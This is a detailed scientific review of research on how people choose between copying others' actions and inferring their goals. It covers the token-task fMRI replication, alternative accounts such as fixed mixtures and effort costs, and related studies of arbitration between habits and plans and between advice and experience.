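### What a fixed mixture predicts

Even if people always gave goal inference the same weight, they would behave differently in different conditions. With flat odds, the machines' values are closer together, so goal inference separates the machines less and copying has more effect on the final choice.

In the example, the revised model predicts that the observer will pick C 62% of the time with steep odds and 37% with flat odds. If the weight stays fixed at 0.63, halfway between the revised model's two weights, the predictions are 55% and 42%, so about half of the drop occurs without arbitration. A fixed mixture would also need no more parameters than the revised model, because the constant weight would replace the bias.

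Levy and colleagues found that, of seven models, a fixed mixture with a weight of roughly 0.64 on goal inference fitted best. They suggest that people mainly infer goals but sometimes resort to copying when their attention lapses or they can't make sense of the demonstrator. The second explanation is close to what the revised controller describes, but lapses of attention would not depend on reliability. None of the seven models had a weight that changed with reliability, so the result isn't evidence against the controller. The large online study in *Emulation and Imitation during Observational Learning* later compared fixed and changing mixtures.

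### What an effort-cost account predicts

Another possibility is that people weigh the effort of inferring a goal against the benefit. Vélez, Wu and Cushman (2022), in *Representational exchange in social learning*, propose that social learning involves a trade-off between how much effort a computation takes and how flexible its result is. On this view, people should copy when inference isn't worth the effort.

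For the token task, this account makes much the same prediction as the controller. Flat odds reduce what the observer can earn by knowing the goal, so they should encourage copying. Levy and colleagues found in simulations that goal inference earned more than either kind of copying, and that its advantage grew as each boat's catch became more predictable. A person could therefore respond sensibly to the odds without tracking reliability.

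The two accounts differ on whether stakes affect the choice between copying and inference. If the valuable token paid ten times as much, inference would be worth more effort, but the machines' odds and the observer's beliefs would not change, so neither would emulation reliability. Levy and colleagues tested this in their fishing game. In half of the blocks, called festival days, the valuable fish earned ten times the usual reward. The researchers used simulations to choose a rate of goal changes at which inference clearly earned more than copying, and they drew attention to the stakes with a festival picture, a pink frame and a comprehension question.

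The stakes had no detectable effect. On the critical choices that distinguished the strategies, the odds of choosing in line with goal inference barely differed between festival and ordinary days (p = 0.84). The 95% confidence interval runs from about a 23% decrease in those odds to a 24% increase, so a small effect is possible but a large one is unlikely. The estimated weight on goal inference was 0.63 for high stakes and 0.64 for low stakes.

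This counts against the idea that people deliberately save effort by copying when little is at stake, at least in this kind of task. Effort may still affect the choice in other tasks. Earlier experiments on trial-and-error learning found that higher stakes made people plan more, provided that planning earned them more. Levy and colleagues think that working out which fish the demonstrator wants may be too easy to be worth avoiding, since the game showed participants what each boat tends to catch. They also question whether copying always takes less effort than inferring goals. Some research suggests that people think about other minds automatically, and apes tend to reproduce results, while precise copying seems to be a human speciality.

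The null result is also compatible with an explanation based on difficulty, because a task can be difficult without demanding much effort. Otto (2026) gives the example of perceiving a degraded image. Machines with similar proportions of colour could be difficult in the same way. People would then make more mistakes when inferring what to choose, and offering them more money might not help.

### Gonzalez and Chang's commentary

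In their commentary on the 2020 paper, Gonzalez and Chang welcome the controller as an advance on simpler models of social learning. They describe its original version, in which a strategy loses weight when it predicts the demonstrator's choices poorly. They especially approve of the simulations, which many modelling studies leave out, and of the decision to recruit a second group of participants. They mainly ask how to interpret a replication when the theory has changed in the meantime.

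Charpentier and colleagues reported so many analyses, across ten models and two groups, that Gonzalez and Chang worry readers will struggle to identify the key results. They also ask whether a preregistered hypothesis should count for more than one devised later that holds in both groups. The controller raises this question, because the preregistered version passed a stricter test but the revised version fits better. The preprint's case for the revised version rests on its success in both groups. Testing it in a third group would be fairer, because results from the first two prompted the revision.

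Gonzalez and Chang also warn that requiring an effect to appear in two small studies will discard many real effects. If each study has a 50% chance of detecting an effect, both will detect it only 25% of the time. They suggest that combining the two groups might have shown effects that neither could show alone. Their warning weakens the case for dropping copying reliability, which rested partly on a brain signal that failed to replicate. People may track how well copying works even though scans of 30 people did not reliably show it.

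They also warn that because brain scanning is expensive, only well-funded laboratories may be able to publish this kind of work if journals come to expect a built-in replication. Online experiments avoid much of that cost for questions about behaviour. For example, comparing the revised controller with a fixed mixture requires only data on people's choices.

Finally, Gonzalez and Chang ask whether the models apply beyond this experiment. Levy and colleagues' results partly answer this question, since goal inference combined with one-step copying also did best in their game with boats and fish. But that game kept the same basic structure, with three options, a hidden goal and a demonstrator who never makes a mistake. If the demonstrator sometimes made mistakes, an observer would have another reason to doubt an inferred goal, and neither version of the controller accounts for this.

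## What the brain scans showed and what replicated

Both groups played the token task inside an fMRI scanner, so Charpentier and colleagues could look for brain activity that followed the quantities in their model. If the brain works like the original controller, some of its activity should follow the reliability of each strategy from trial to trial. The researchers expected these signals in the vlPFC and frontopolar cortex, and perhaps in the TPJ. An earlier study had found such signals in the first two regions for two ways of learning from experience. They also expected goal inference to involve regions for thinking about other minds, and copying to involve the premotor, inferior parietal and dorsolateral prefrontal areas that respond to other people's actions.

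### The same analysis for two groups

The researchers scanned the 30 people in Study 1 between November 2017 and January 2018, for nearly an hour each. They then preregistered how they would process the scans, which statistical models they would use and which brain regions they would examine. From October 2018 they recruited 33 new people for Study 2. They excluded one for moving too much, one because of an incidental finding and one for missing more than a fifth of the responses, which left 30. A brain map from Study 1 on NeuroVault, *Global RPE*, posted under the username ccharpen, is dated 25 September 2018, which fits this order of events.

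Between the studies, the laboratory upgraded its scanner from a Siemens Trio to a Siemens Prisma. Study 2 therefore tested whether the results would replicate on a different scanner as well as with different participants.

The plan named eight regions: the TPJ and vlPFC on each side of the brain, the medial orbitofrontal cortex, the dmPFC, the preSMA and the dorsal striatum. Apart from the striatum, each was a sphere 8 millimetres in radius around a location from earlier research, which for the dmPFC and preSMA was Collette and colleagues' study. The researchers chose no region to cover the frontopolar cortex, or the premotor, parietal and dorsolateral areas where they expected copying signals. They partly made up for this by searching the whole brain in Study 1 and retesting some of the resulting clusters in Study 2.

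For each region, the researchers averaged the signal within each person and tested whether the group's average differed from zero. They did not correct the Study 1 results for the number of regions, because they wanted to generate hypotheses for Study 2. Without a correction, at least one of eight unresponsive regions would pass a 5% threshold by chance about a third of the time. Most of the evidence therefore comes from Study 2, which tested only the regions that passed Study 1. A given unresponsive region would pass both studies only once in 400 attempts.

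### Signals in the preregistered analysis

On an observed trial, the machines appeared first, then the video of the demonstrator's choice, then the token. The pauses between these events varied in length, which helped the researchers tell which event the brain was responding to. They looked for each signal at the moments when the model would use it.

| Signal | When the researchers looked for it | Regions in Study 1 | Regions that held in Study 2 |
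|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation reliability | When machines appeared, when the demonstrator chose, and when the demonstrator's token appeared (combined) | Right vlPFC, both TPJs | Right vlPFC, left TPJ |
| Reliability difference (emulation minus copying) | Same moments | Right vlPFC, both TPJs, dmPFC | Left TPJ, dmPFC |
| Belief update (KL divergence) | When the demonstrator chose | dmPFC, preSMA, dorsal striatum | All three |
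| Copying reliability | Same moments as emulation reliability | Medial orbitofrontal cortex | None |
| Value of the chosen machine | When machines appeared on participants' own trials | Medial orbitofrontal cortex (activity rose with value), preSMA (activity fell) | Both |

Nine of these 13 regional results replicated in Study 2, and those for belief updates replicated most consistently. Besides the three regions in the table, the whole-brain search in Study 1 had found six clusters, in the anterior insula and inferior frontal gyrus on both sides, the right inferior parietal cortex, and the preSMA extending into the cingulate. All six responded again in Study 2.

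The value signals also replicated in both regions, although the whole-brain search in Study 1 had found no cluster for value. In both studies, the medial orbitofrontal cortex was more active when the observer should have been surer which token was valuable.

The results for emulation reliability replicated less consistently. The right vlPFC and a cluster in the right anterior insula responded again in Study 2. The effect also replicated in the left TPJ but not the right. This is poor evidence that the two sides differ, because the average response in Study 2 was 0.20 on the left and 0.14 on the right, and it varied widely between people on both sides.

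### The copying signals that disappeared

The brain signals for copying reliability found in Study 1 did not hold in Study 2, although they had looked like one of the stronger findings. In Study 1, the *t* statistic (the average response divided by its standard error) was 3.67 in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, higher than for emulation reliability or belief updates in any of the eight regions. The whole-brain search found a cluster in the same area, and another in the right inferior parietal cortex where activity fell as copying reliability rose. The signal for the difference between two machines' copying values also replicated poorly in Study 2.

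The new scanner probably doesn't explain the missing response, since the same scans clearly showed belief updates. Sample size could still matter. If the orbitofrontal response were as large as it appeared in Study 1, a second group of 30 would have about a 97% chance of showing it on a one-tailed test. If it were half as large, the chance would be about 55%. Study 2 is therefore good evidence against a strong signal for copying reliability in this region, but it can't rule out a weaker one.

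Of the signals in the scans, the reliability difference was closest to the original controller, which subtracts one rating from the other. However, activity that reflects only one of the ratings can still correlate with the difference between them. If emulation reliability falls from 0.9 to 0.2 while copying reliability stays at 0.4, the difference falls from 0.5 to −0.2, and activity that follows emulation reliability alone also falls. A region that compares the two should also become less active when copying reliability rises.

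Charpentier and colleagues checked whether these regions compare the reliability of emulation and copying by estimating the response to each separately. Activity rose with emulation reliability, but there was no robust evidence in either study that it fell with copying reliability. The apparent comparison was mainly a response to emulation reliability.

These failures led the researchers to revise the model, which now uses one-step copying and a weight set by emulation reliability alone. They present the change as an example of brain data improving a psychological theory. But the missing signals justify the change only if they were missing because the original model described copying badly, not because the experiment was too small to detect them.

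### What the revised analysis found

One-step copying should produce a different brain signal. A running score usually changes after every choice, but a one-step copier has nothing to update when the demonstrator repeats the last choice. The researchers therefore looked for activity that increased when the demonstrator could have picked the same machine again but picked the other one. They coded each observed choice as 1 for a repeat, −1 for a change and 0 if the previous machine was unavailable.

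This code only approximates what a one-step copier would learn. In the blue-token example, the demonstrator picks C over B, and then B over A while C is out of order. The second choice is coded 0, even though it would make the copier switch from C to B if offered both.

The table gives the *t* statistics for the revised analysis. With 30 people, a one-tailed test requires a *t* of about 1.70 and a two-tailed test about 2.05.

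| Signal | Region | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation reliability | Right vlPFC | 2.90 | 2.84 |
| Emulation reliability | Left TPJ | 1.80 | 2.23 |
| Emulation reliability | Right TPJ | 2.52 | 1.65 |
| Belief update | dmPFC | 2.63 | 2.72 |
| Belief update | preSMA | 3.09 | 2.96 |
| Belief update | Dorsal striatum | 2.00 | 2.07 |
| Belief update | Right TPJ | 1.84 | 1.66 |
| Change of choice | preSMA | 2.78 | 2.14 |

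Charpentier and colleagues report one-tailed *P* values for these regions. This is reasonable in Study 2, because Study 1 had already set the expected direction. It is more lenient in Study 1, where they also used one-tailed values for negative responses, such as the preSMA's response to value. Counting effects in either direction at a one-tailed threshold doubles the rate of false positives.

The right vlPFC, the dmPFC and both preSMA signals are significant in both studies on the stricter two-tailed test. The dorsal striatum narrowly misses significance on that test in Study 1. None of the three TPJ results is significant on it in both studies, and the two for the right TPJ in Study 2 miss even the one-tailed threshold (*P* = 0.055 and 0.054). The researchers describe these two as trend-level effects.

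The TPJ may still respond to emulation reliability. Gonzalez and Chang suggest combining the two groups. Judging by the averages and standard deviations in the preprint, this gives a *t* of about 2.9 for emulation reliability on each side, which is significant in a two-tailed test. But once the groups are combined, neither can serve as an independent replication of the other, so this can't replace testing a third group.

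Charpentier and colleagues also searched the whole brain for areas that responded in both studies. Responses to emulation reliability appeared in the anterior cingulate, the insula on both sides and the supramarginal gyrus, part of the lower parietal lobe. Responses to changes of choice appeared in the preSMA and neighbouring supplementary motor area, the inferior parietal cortex on both sides, the left motor cortex and the left dlPFC. This second set of areas is much closer to the network the researchers had expected for copying.

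The abstract of *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation* lists the vlPFC, TPJ and rostral (front) cingulate as representing emulation reliability, but the evidence for the three is not equally strong. The vlPFC result held in a preregistered region under both models, each TPJ result is borderline in at least one study, and the cingulate result comes from the exploratory search.

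### How much the revision changed

The calculations for emulation reliability and belief updates stayed the same, so the preregistered results still support those signals. The researchers defined the choice-change signal after seeing both sets of scans, so it has no preregistered support.

How much this matters depends on how many alternatives the researchers tried. The preprint describes model 10 but not model 11, although one caption mentions "exploratory models 10-11". The 11 could be a slip or a leftover from an earlier draft, but it leaves some doubt about how many revised models there were.

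Charpentier and colleagues also compared the statistical models of the brain data as a whole, using the exceedance probability, which is the probability that a model describes more people than any of its rivals. Averaged across the brain's grey matter, it was 0.86 for the revised version in Study 1 and 0.95 in Study 2. But the revised version included an added signal for whether the demonstrator's previous machine was available. When that machine was unavailable, a large network became more active, including the dmPFC, the preSMA, the insula and parts of the visual and parietal cortex. The added signal may account for some of the better fit, so the comparison isn't specific evidence for one-step copying or for a controller that ignores copying reliability.

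### What the update signals could reflect

Belief updates and changes of choice often happen together. For example, if the demonstrator picks C over B and then A over C, a one-step copier has a new choice to repeat, and an observer who infers goals can rule out blue and settle on green. The average correlation between the two signals was 0.35, so they shared about 12% of their variation.

The researchers put both signals into the same statistical model, so each result in the table reflects activity that the other signal can't explain. This is the right way to handle a correlation of that size. It works less well if the signals only approximate what people compute, because some of the activity from one process can be attributed to the other.

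The preSMA region responded to both signals. In the whole-brain maps, the choice-change cluster lay in the preSMA and supplementary motor area, while the belief-update cluster lay further forward and extended into the dmPFC. The clusters did not overlap, which Charpentier and colleagues take as a sign of separate processes. But the maps show only the points that passed a threshold, so a point that responds similarly to both signals may appear in only one map. Comparing the two responses directly at each point would be more convincing.

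Surprise could also explain the belief-update signal, since it equals the belief update in this task. Gonzalez and Chang call the result a surprise signal and note that it appeared in regions associated with the salience network, a set of areas that respond to important or unexpected events. The insula and cingulate may therefore have responded to surprise, whether or not the observer was inferring a goal. Charpentier and colleagues likewise suggest that activity in the insula and inferior frontal gyrus may reflect the extra attention that goal inference requires.

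The choice-change signal has a different weakness: it might appear even in an observer who never copies. It occurred while participants watched the demonstrator press a button, and the machines stayed in place, so a new choice also meant a new button press. Charpentier and colleagues point out that the premotor and parietal areas overlap substantially with the human mirror neuron system, and they suggest that the activity may reflect an update to the action an imitator would choose. But areas that respond to seen movements might simply respond more to a new movement than to a repeated one.

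Brain activity at the end of each trial is better evidence that participants thought about goals. When a token came out, activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate rose with the model's estimate of its value at that point. Participants never saw whether a token paid, and someone who only copied actions would have no reason to value one colour over another. Familiarity might contribute, since the valuable colour also comes out more often, but we would expect this result if people had inferred which token the demonstrator wanted.

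### Reliability, ease and reward

Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that emulation reliability is highest when the best machine is easiest to pick out. Brain activity that rises with reliability may therefore rise only because the decision is easy.

Activity in the vlPFC increased as reliability rose. If the region were working harder on difficult trials, its activity would have fallen, so the result rules out that version of the explanation. The region might still respond to clear evidence, to a feeling of confidence, or to the better prospects of winning.

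The last possibility is a particular concern because steep odds pay better. The revised analysis did not include a separate measure of expected reward when the machines appeared, so some of the activity that it attributes to reliability could reflect expected winnings.

Comparing trials within the steep blocks would remove the difference in the machines' appearance. If vlPFC activity in those blocks depended on whether the demonstrator's choices had identified the valuable token, the difference would not be due to how easily people could read the colours. Expected reward would still differ, because someone who knows which token is valuable can expect more from the best machine. Separating reward from reliability would require changing the tokens' values, as Levy and colleagues did with the fish in their game.

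### Whether any of these regions does the switching

Even if vlPFC activity tracked only reliability, that would not show that the vlPFC shifts control between strategies. The region could pass the reliability signal to a controller elsewhere, or the signal could be a by-product of comparing the machines, with no influence on which strategy a person uses.

The way the researchers calculated reliability makes this problem worse. In the revised model, emulation reliability depends on the machines' odds and the demonstrator's choices, but not on any of the three parameters fitted to the participant's own choices. Apart from differences in scaling, two people who saw the same trials would get the same reliability signal even if one always inferred goals and the other always copied. The scans therefore show that activity follows how clearly the demonstrations point to one machine, but they don't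 show whether people changed strategy as a result.

A person who used a fixed mixture of strategies could produce the same scans. They would still have to infer the goal and value the machines, and those values would favour one machine more clearly on some trials than on others. The model's arbitration weight can't distinguish a fixed mixture from a changing one, because it rises whenever emulation reliability rises. The relationship is almost linear over the range from 0 to 1, so brain activity that tracks one will almost always track the other.

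A link with individual behaviour would be more informative. If the vlPFC controls the balance between copying and goal inference, people whose vlPFC responds more strongly to reliability should also shift more between the two. The main text of the preprint reports no such test, although its analysis of participants' own trials did use their fitted parameters. When the model gave a higher probability to choosing by goal inference, activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex was higher, and when it gave a higher probability to choosing by copying, activity in the preSMA was lower. These signals relate to the choices each strategy favours, not to how the brain decides between the strategies.

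Charpentier and colleagues write only that the regions "may be involved in implementing the arbitration process", and they call for studies of connectivity and brain stimulation. Some later descriptions go further. In their 2026 review, Morishita and Suzuki write that the ventral prefrontal cortex "has been shown to dynamically control the weights" given to the two strategies, a causal claim that the scans can't support.

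Connectivity studies test whether activity in two regions becomes more closely linked under particular conditions. For this controller, the vlPFC might be more strongly coupled with the dmPFC when people infer goals, and with premotor areas when they copy. According to the preprint, the existing scans could be used to look for this, and Charpentier names connectivity as a next step in *Watch and Learn*, Caltech's news article about the study. *Neurocomputational mechanisms engaged in detecting cooperative and competitive intentions of others* reports this kind of evidence for a different social judgement, in which participants had to work out whether another player was cooperating or competing. The ventral striatum and vmPFC tracked reliability, and their coupling with other regions increased when participants judged the player to be competitive. Coupling is a correlation, so finding it would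 make a controller more plausible but wouldn't prove that one exists.

Brain stimulation could test whether the vlPFC causes people to switch between copying and inferring goals. If it does, disrupting it should leave people able to do both, but how much they rely on each should no longer depend on reliability. If disruption instead made people worse at inferring goals in every condition, the region would more likely be part of the inference process itself. Studies of people with vlPFC damage could look for the same pattern. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity with millisecond timing, could show whether a reliability signal comes before the choice it is supposed to influence.

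No one appears to have published a connectivity, stimulation, lesion or EEG study of how people switch between copying actions and inferring goals. On this topic, Morishita and Suzuki cite only the 2020 paper and a later study of autism-like traits.

The nearest causal evidence comes from Kang and colleagues, who used magnetic pulses to disrupt an area centred about 1.5 centimetres from the middle of Charpentier and colleagues' preSMA region. The pulses impaired learning from a good demonstrator's choices over many trials, but had no significant effect on how often participants picked exactly what the demonstrator had just picked. If the preSMA were essential for this one-step copying, as its response to changes of choice might suggest, the pulses should have impaired it too. But the pulses only partly suppress activity, and the experiment could not test the switch between copying and inferring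 goals because the task gave participants no hidden goal to infer.

Another scanning study has not yet confirmed the reliability signal. In *Neuro-computational Mechanism of Reliability-based Arbitration between Observational and Experiential Learning*, Wu, Charpentier and O'Doherty scanned 32 people who could learn both from a partner's choices and from their own results. They found brain activity related to the value of the options under each kind of learning, and planned to look for the reliability signals next.

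## Whether one controller serves other kinds of learning

Charpentier and colleagues adapted their controller from research on how people switch between habits and plans. In their scans, activity in the right vlPFC rose with the reliability of emulation, and an earlier study had linked the same region to the balance between habit and planning. One controller might therefore divide influence among many kinds of social and nonsocial learning.

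### Switching between habits and plans

A commuter who walks to the usual platform without thinking is acting from habit. If the line is closed, they have to plan another route using what they know about the network. In computational terms, habit is model-free and planning is model-based. Keßler and colleagues built this distinction into their simulated learners. Planning adapts faster than habit but takes more computation.

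The habit and planning systems often agree on the best choice, according to *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation*. An early theory held that when they disagree, the system with the less uncertain predictions takes control. In 2014, Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty modeled this idea and looked for the model's signals in the brain. Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), who extended the model in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty*, explain that such a controller has to run on little computation, since an elaborate calculation of uncertainty would use up what habits save. The 2014 model therefore judges each system by its accumulated errors. It rates habit as less reliable when rewards differ from what the learner expected (reward prediction errors), and planning as less reliable when an action leads somewhere unexpected (state prediction errors).

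In Kim and colleagues' version of the task, 24 people made two choices in a row to win silver, red or blue tokens. The screen showed how many cents each token was worth on that trial, and the values kept changing, which made stored habits a poor guide. In some blocks, a choice led to one state 90% of the time and another 10%. In others the split was 50–50, which made planning unreliable. If the state prediction error is 1 minus the probability that the learner gave to the state that came up, a learner who knows the odds has an average error of 0.18 in the 90–10 blocks and 0.5 in the 50–50 blocks.

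*Advanced Reinforcement Learning and Its Connections with Brain Neuroscience* gives the rule that moves the weight in a controller of this type:

change in weight on planning = φ × (1 − weight) − ψ × weight

Here φ is the rate of moving from habit to planning and ψ is the rate of moving back. Both depend on how reliable each system is. Suppose φ is 0.3, ψ is 0.1 and the weight on planning is 0.5. If each trial is one step, the weight rises to 0.6 on the next trial and, if the rates stay the same, settles at 0.75.

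The token-task controller, by contrast, calculates the weight afresh on every trial, so a person's previous balance has no direct effect on the next one. It also bases emulation's reliability on how certain the observer is, rather than on the observer's errors. If the valuable token changes from blue to green and one choice by the demonstrator reveals this, the observer moves from near certainty about blue to certainty about green, and emulation reliability stays high. A rating based on errors would fall, because the observer has just made a large error.

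Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014) found that activity in the vlPFC on both sides of the brain tracked the reliability of habit and planning. In later scans of 28 people, *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* found the errors used to estimate that reliability: state prediction errors in the insula and dlPFC, and reward prediction errors in the ventral striatum. These findings matched earlier results. Ding's 2025 thesis from O'Doherty's laboratory, *Core Reinforcement Learning Computations Underlying Distinct Behavioral Strategies*, reports that three types of prediction error guide the balance between habit and planning, so the 2014 model may have left one out.

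Reliability does not fully explain the balance, though. Kim and colleagues also varied whether people had two or four options at the second choice. People tended to plan more when the task was more complex, and fell back on habit only when the outcomes of their actions were also hard to predict. The researchers had expected four options to overwhelm planning and push people toward habit.

### Changing the balance with brain stimulation

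*Neurostimulation Reveals Context-Dependent Arbitration Between Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* tested whether the vlPFC affects the balance between habit and planning. The researchers passed a weak electric current through the scalp over a part of the left vlPFC that earlier work had linked to the reliability of both systems. Excitatory and inhibitory currents shifted control in opposite directions. The stimulation also changed how often people switched.

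Research on copying and goal inference lacks causal evidence like this. But this evidence comes from the left vlPFC, and only the right vlPFC responded to emulation reliability in the token task. Stimulating the right vlPFC while people played the token task would be a more relevant test.

The balance can also shift because one of the systems changes, rather than the controller. In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) found that disrupting the right dlPFC made people rely more on habit. Disrupting the left dlPFC impaired planning only in people with low working memory capacity. The disruption could have made planning harder, so that people relied on habit instead.

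*Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* shows how a model can help separate the two explanations. In this study, monkeys could learn either which picture or which action led to a reward. Those with damage to the ventral striatum relied more on actions, but a change in one parameter of the researchers' model could account for this without any fault in arbitration.

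The change in switching is better evidence that the stimulation affected the controller itself. The opposite effects of the two currents on the vlPFC could also arise if one current improved planning and the other impaired it.

### A mixture of experts

O'Doherty and colleagues extend the idea to many systems in *Why and how the brain weights contributions from a mixture of experts* (2021). They propose that the brain contains several "experts", each of which suggests what to do. The brain tracks how reliable each expert's predictions are and gives more control to the more reliable ones, while favoring simple experts over complex ones. They suggest that the anterior prefrontal cortex contributes to this, and that a single mechanism may weight social and non-social experts at the same time.

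The original token-task formula, without its personal bias, extends naturally to any number of systems:

weight of one system = e^(its reliability) / sum of e^(reliability) over all systems

Charpentier and colleagues suggest that goal inference, copying and vicarious reward learning might compete in this way. If the three strategies had reliabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the formula would give them 47%, 32% and 21% of the control. Charpentier and colleagues also speculate that the vlPFC could arbitrate between learned actions and automatic reactions to cues, or between plans based on different assumptions about the world.

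The token task supports this proposal less clearly than it first appears. A mixture of experts compares the reliability of different systems, but the revised token-task model does not include the reliability of copying. The two are compatible if copying has constant reliability, because the personal bias in the revised formula would include that constant. But the brain would then be comparing goal inference with a fixed standard, and the experiment would provide no evidence that the brain tracks the reliability of a second expert.

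The preference for simple experts also needs a more exact definition. Kim and colleagues' participants planned more when they had more options, even though each plan then required more computation. A theory with many experts can also explain almost any result after the fact by adding another. To be testable, it has to specify in advance which experts are available, how to measure each one's reliability, and how much complexity counts against them.

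### Are copying and goal inference just habit and planning?

If one controller handles both pairs of strategies, the pairs may be the same. Copying resembles habit because it is simple and slow to adapt to a new goal without a new demonstration. Goal inference resembles planning because it uses knowledge of what each option leads to. On this view, the token task only measured habit and planning again, in people who were watching someone else. Charpentier and colleagues reject this objection for three main reasons.

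#### Observers never saw rewards

Model-free learning depends on rewards, and its closest social equivalent is vicarious reward learning, which the token task made impossible. Charpentier and colleagues add that one-step copying doesn't build up values over time.

This rules out ordinary model-free learning from visible rewards, but not the same learning process with a different input. In value shaping, the best-fitting account in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, another person's choice acts as a small reward. Learned copying uses the same error-correction formula. The reply works better for one-step copying, but even that behaves much like learned copying with a learning rate of 1. The gap between copying and model-free learning is therefore narrower than the reply implies.

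#### Goal inference runs backwards

Charpentier and colleagues point out that model-based learning doesn't usually involve inferring someone else's goal from their choices, as inverse reinforcement learning does.

Their strongest reply is that participants in Kim and colleagues' task had no hidden goal to infer, because the screen showed what each token was worth. In the token task, participants had to work out which token the demonstrator wanted before they could plan well.

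But the emulation model does more than infer goals. Once the observer believes that blue is valuable, they still have to compare the machines' chances of dispensing a blue token, which is a simple form of planning. Emulation reliability comes from this second step, so it falls when the machines' odds are similar, even if the observer is certain of the goal. Goal inference is more than planning, but the signal that sets its weight partly measures how clear-cut the planning step is, so the objection may still be partly right about the controller.

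#### The brain regions differ

Charpentier and colleagues note that studies of model-based learning don't usually find activity in the TPJ, which responded during emulation in the token task. The premotor and inferior parietal areas linked to copying also differ from those usually linked to habit or planning.

This is the weakest reply because it compares separate experiments with different displays. The TPJ results were also borderline and could reflect attention. The regions partly overlap, since the insula responded to belief updates in the token task and to state prediction errors in research on planning. The premotor activity may have depended on the video of the demonstrator's button press. *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* raises the possibility that people copy visible movements through an automatic motor response, but copy choices by changing the value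 they assign to them. Hiding the movement could therefore change which regions respond.

Scanning the same people on both tasks would allow a better comparison. If copying and habit are the same process, activity related to one should predict activity related to the other at the same points in the brain, and an intervention that weakens one should weaken the other.

### Weighing advice against experience

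In *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems*, Diaconescu, Stecy and colleagues (2020) looked for a controller in a different social situation. Participants predicted whether the next card would be blue or green. On each trial, they watched a two-second video of an advisor holding up a card to recommend a colour. They then made a prediction, bet between one and ten points on it, and saw the result. They could follow the advisor or rely on what they had learned from earlier cards.

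The advisors had information that was correct 80% of the time, but they had financial incentives to help at some stages and mislead at others. The researchers used videos from earlier face-to-face sessions, choosing moments when the advisors had truly intended to help or mislead. Overall, the advice was correct on 56% of trials. Over the 160 trials, the advice and the cards each had stable and volatile phases, which varied independently. The researchers recruited 48 people and analysed data from 38.

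Their model learns how accurate the advice is, how likely each colour is, and how quickly each of these is changing. It sets the balance using *precision*, the inverse of uncertainty. Leaving out personal bias, the weight is

weight on advice = precision of advice prediction / (precision of advice prediction + precision of card prediction)

If the prediction from advice has a precision of 6 and the prediction from the person's own experience has a precision of 3, advice gets a weight of 6/9, or 0.67. When the advisor becomes erratic, the advice prediction becomes less precise and the person gives more weight to their own experience.

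When advice was volatile, people took it less often and bet fewer points. They bet more when the model's weight favoured advice. On average, they relied on the advisor more than precision alone would justify. In *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, people instead gave their own results more weight than another player's choices. The difference may be because Diaconescu and colleagues told participants that the advisor generally knew more than they did.

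The full arbitration model fitted best of the nine models compared, and best described an estimated 63% of participants. The other models either simplified the learning or used only one source of information. As with the token task, none was a fixed mixture. A fixed mixture could explain some of the same behaviour, because an advisor whose advice seems about as reliable as a coin toss will have little influence on a prediction even if the weight never changes.

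In the scans, activity in the right dlPFC and the midbrain rose as people gave more weight to their own experience. Activity in the right amygdala, vlPFC, TPJ and several lower and inner frontal regions rose as they gave more weight to advice. The right vlPFC cluster overlapped significantly with the one Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty had found in their study of habit and planning. Diaconescu and colleagues conclude that the lateral prefrontal cortex arbitrates between several types of learning, while the involvement of other regions depends on the source of the information.

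The three studies agree on the location more than on the calculation.

| | Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty | Token task | Diaconescu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies | Habit and planning | Copying and goal inference | Own experience and advice |
| What raises reliability | Few recent prediction errors | One machine having a much higher value | Precise predictions |
| What vlPFC activity tracked | The reliability of both systems | The reliability of goal inference | The weight on advice |

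A single controller could produce all three patterns if it received different inputs in each task. But the vlPFC is involved in many demanding activities, and overlapping clusters in different groups of people don't show that the same neurons were active. The direction of the response is also uncertain. When Diaconescu and colleagues compared stable and volatile phases without using the model's weight, a nearby part of the right vlPFC responded more strongly to the stability of the cards than to that of the advice.

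Brain activity that seems to reflect arbitration might instead reflect people's confidence. Diaconescu and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing responses to the model's weight with responses to the size of people's bets. The weight had the larger effect in areas including the midbrain and amygdala, but they don't list the vlPFC among these areas. The experiment also had no non-social control condition, so the results may apply to any indirect source of information.

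### Deciding when to watch

In the token task, the computer decided when participants watched and when they played. Outside the laboratory, people often have to decide for themselves whether watching someone is worth the time. Ying, Truong and colleagues studied this decision in an online game (*Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, 2026).

Players moved around a grid to reach a treasure chest. Coloured barriers blocked some chests, and passing one required an amulet of the same colour. Several wizards stood on the grid, but only one of each colour had the amulet, and the player didn't know which. Computer-controlled characters were also looking for chests, and each had its own goal. On every turn, the player could move or watch another character take one step. Moving cost 3 points, talking to a wizard cost 5 and watching cost 1. Unspent points counted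 toward a bonus.

The four experiments added difficulties one at a time, with 298 people in the final samples.

1. There was one chest and one expert, who knew which wizard had the amulet.
2. There were three chests, so players also had to work out which one the expert wanted.
3. There were two experts, so players had to choose whom to watch.
4. A novice replaced one of the experts. The novice didn't know where the amulet was and had to search for it.

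Ying and colleagues propose a *Rational Mentalizing* model, which watches only if it expects watching to reduce the total cost. It considers every plausible combination of what the other character wants and knows. For each one, it simulates how many steps of watching would reveal the right wizard, and how much it would then cost to finish the game. It weights the results by how probable each combination is:

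expected cost of watching = Σ probability × (steps of watching × 1 point + remaining cost)

The model compares this with the loss from acting immediately. After every step of watching, it updates its beliefs about the character and repeats the comparison.

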